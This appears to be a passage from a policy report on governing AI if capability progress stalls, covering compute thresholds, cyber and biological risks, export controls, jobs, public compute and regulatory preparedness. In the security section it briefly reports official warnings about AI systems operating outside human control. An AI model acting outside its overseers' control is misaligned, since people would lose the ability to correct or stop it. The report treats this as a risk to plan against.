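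A compute threshold would probably become outdated more slowly in a stall. If algorithmic efficiency rises 3.5-fold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP now will take 10^25 in about 22 months. If compute stopped growing, the same tenfold gain would take about seven years, according to Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model with β = 1. AI systems that found better algorithms without more chips could shorten that time considerably.

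Lowering the threshold would bring in many harmless models. Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP by May 2025. Regulators could instead test models for dangerous abilities, but only after training, and the tests need skilled staff. The AI Act combines the two approaches. The European Commission can change the threshold as methods improve, and can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or number of users. In a stall, regulators would need to use those powers more often.

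### Security risks that remain

The Government Office for Science warns that AI could cause significant harm even without dramatic improvements. Its examples include cyberattacks, misuse of AI in science, systems that operate outside human control, and people's dependence on AI.

Attackers already exploit software flaws so quickly that in over 70 per cent of cases in 2026, software companies had almost no time to fix the flaw first, up 20 percentage points from a year earlier, according to IMF figures reported by MyJoyOnline. The Bank of England says better AI agents and open-weight models are making cyberattacks and technical failures a more prominent threat to financial stability.

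If the best closed models stopped improving, open-weight models could match them in less than a year at the recent pace, provided their developers still had enough chips. A company that runs a closed model can refuse dangerous requests, monitor for misuse and close accounts. Developers of open-weight models can't do this when people run the models on their own computers, and they can't recall the copies. When testers find a dangerous ability in a closed model, governments should plan for anyone to have access to that ability within about a year.

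A stall would help defenders secure software. While AI models keep improving, each generation can find software flaws that the last one missed. If they stopped improving, defenders could search important software with the best models available and fix what they found, and attackers would find fewer new flaws each year. Hospitals and local councils would benefit only if they installed the fixes, so governments might need to pay for that work.

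Governments would need barriers to biological risks outside the models. A person with a capable model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill to make a dangerous pathogen. Companies that make DNA to order can check who their customers are and screen orders for dangerous sequences. These checks would remain useful whether or not AI progress stopped, though better models might help people disguise their orders.

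### Export controls when chips are scarce

A worldwide limit on compute could weaken the case for export controls. China's best models usually trail the American ones by less than a year, and a leader that has stopped improving is easier to catch. Controls can do little to stop China from catching up, because matching a fixed standard takes relatively few chips. By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably brought into China about 66 times the computing power DeepSeek would need to complete the first phase of V4-Pro's training in under six weeks.

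On the other hand, scarcity could make the controls harder to evade, because smugglers would have to outbid other buyers for every chip. Chips would also still matter after China caught up, because a country with seven times as much compute can run about seven times as many copies of an equally good model.

Both arguments can be right. In a stall, export controls would have less influence on who has the best model and more on how widely each country can use its models. The cause of the stall would also matter.

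| Cause | Likely effect on US controls |
|---|---|
| Chips stop improving | Weaker over time, as Chinese factories catch up with a fixed standard |
| Memory runs short | Stronger, since the three main suppliers of high-bandwidth memory are outside China |
| Taiwan's factories are lost | Few new chips left to control, so existing chips and China's own factories matter more |
| Demand collapses | Weaker, as cheap chips reach the second-hand market |

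If demand collapsed and owners sold 5 per cent of the 20 million H100 equivalents bought by the end of 2025, a million would enter the second-hand market. That is more than the estimated total smuggled into China by that date. Officials would have to track resales as well as new chips.

Export controls would also cost Nvidia more in a bust than in a shortage. In a shortage, Nvidia could sell the chips barred from China to other buyers and lose little revenue. If demand fell, it would have unsold chips and a strong reason to lobby for access to the Chinese market. A government that wants to keep controls in a bust should decide in advance how to respond to that lobbying.

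### Jobs

The IMF estimates that AI could affect about 40 per cent of jobs worldwide and 60 per cent in advanced economies, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Boom Could Trigger Sharp Equity Market Correction* (2026). Affected workers would not necessarily lose their jobs, since AI can also make them more productive. Many of the effects could come after models stop improving. The Government Office for Science expects companies to keep finding new ways to build existing AI into their products and work, and it expects routine tasks to become more automated even if AI capability stays relatively low.

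Suppose 20 per cent of employers in an occupation use AI, another 10 per cent adopt it each year, and each needs a tenth fewer workers after adopting it. After six years, 80 per cent would use AI and employment in the occupation would be about 6 per cent lower, even though the models had not changed. Higher demand from the firms' customers could offset some of the loss, and a chip shortage that made AI expensive could slow adoption.

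A stall would make retraining easier to plan. People who start a two-year course need some confidence that AI won't be able to do the job they are training for by the time they finish. If models stopped improving, colleges could study which tasks existing systems do badly and train people for them.

A bust would also cause ordinary unemployment. A builder who lost work on a data centre might need income support until construction recovered, while an accounts clerk whose employer had automated the job might need a new occupation. Governments would need data on why employers were cutting jobs, because total unemployment would not distinguish jobs lost to the bust from jobs lost to automation.

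### Public compute and new kinds of chip

Some researchers can't afford enough compute, and a shortage would make this worse. But CSET argued in the early 2020s that governments should not treat compute as the main way to support AI researchers. It recommended that governments attract, train and keep talented researchers, rather than simply try to outspend rivals on compute, if progress comes to depend more on better algorithms and chip designs. The US National AI Research Resource gives researchers access to computing and data, and CSET wanted programs like it to teach them how to use modern AI algorithms and manage large systems. It also recommended that AI researchers work with other computer scientists.

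CSET cited AlphaFold, which made great progress on a long-standing problem in biology without record amounts of compute. Although CSET expected the slowdown too early, its advice could still apply to a later one.

How much talented researchers could help during a stall depends on how well their work can replace missing chips. Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers to this question from two ways of measuring compute. If extra labour achieves little without more chips, these researchers would make little difference at the frontier, though they could still improve smaller models or find new uses for existing models.

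CSET's other argument for supporting researchers with small and moderate budgets is that if only a few rich laboratories can work with the best technology, a handful of companies may dominate the market and fewer people will learn the necessary skills. A public cluster could also let researchers check companies' claims about safety.

A cluster of 10,000 H100s would cost a government about $400 million, or about $40,000 per chip including servers and networking. It could train a useful model or run many smaller experiments, but it would hold only 0.05 per cent of the chips sold by the end of 2025, measured in H100 equivalents. Buying it during a shortage would also take chips from other users. The government would do better to agree on a budget in advance and wait for a bust, when it could buy compute cheaply from struggling owners.

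New kinds of chip, such as optical and analogue ones, take longer to develop, and a company that pays for the early research may never profit from it. This is the usual argument for public funding, and it is stronger if conventional chips are close to their limits. But the gain is so uncertain that a government would do better to fund several small prototypes first, and pay for a factory only after a prototype had worked with real AI models. New chips would come too late to help with a shortage that ended when memory factories opened in 2028, but they could end a longer stall suddenly.

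### Time to prepare or a false sense of safety

People disagree about whether a stall would make AI easier to govern. Optimists think institutions could catch up. Regulators and laboratories could develop tests that don't need replacing every few months, and workers would have time to adapt, as they do in CFG's "A bright winter".

In *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, Leicht (2024) argues that a plateau could leave governments less prepared. People who had warned of rapid progress would seem to have been wrong, so politicians would trust them less, and companies would press for weaker rules to restart growth. Meanwhile, compute would get cheaper and businesses would come to depend on AI. If researchers then found a better method, they could develop it quickly with the cheap compute, and businesses could use it through systems they already had. The new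 method might also carry risks that existing safeguards did not cover.

The danger from cheap compute depends on what caused the plateau. Leicht asks readers to imagine compute a hundred times as cheap, which would take about 15 years at the recent rate of 35 per cent more compute per dollar each year. During a five-year plateau caused by weak investment, compute would become about 4.5 times as cheap. In a compute-limited stall, little or no spare compute would build up, but researchers might collect ideas they couldn't test at scale and then try many at once when new factories opened. Growing dependence on AI is a danger in either case, because dependence can grow without better hardware.

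Neither view has much direct evidence behind it. A stall would give governments time, but they might not use it. Leicht recommends giving regulators the staff, access and tools to follow AI developments themselves. In September 2026, the governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, wrote that understanding and testing AI, and finding credible points at which to intervene, should come before formal regulation, according to The Straits Times. The risk in that order is that AI could advance suddenly while officials had good tests but no power to act on the results. Parliaments could pass limited emergency powers during a quiet period and require officials to have evidence from tests before using those powers.

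| Measure | If progress continues | During a stall | If progress suddenly resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled staff and access to models for regulators | Helps them keep up with new models | Gives them time to improve tests | Helps them assess new methods quickly |
| Compute thresholds backed by capability tests | Limits the number of models to examine | Catches efficient models | Catches new methods that need little compute |
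| Deposits from data centres that order power | Cover individual failed projects | Protect households from some losses | Leave useful power capacity in place |
| Faster software repairs and checks on DNA orders | Reduce harm from new abilities | Reduce harm from open-weight copies | Leave fewer easy targets |

These measures cost money every year, and they would seem least necessary after a long period without progress. A testing agency that depended on an annual budget could lose its specialists before it needed them again. A government could fund the agency for five years or more at a time and require an independent review before any large cut.
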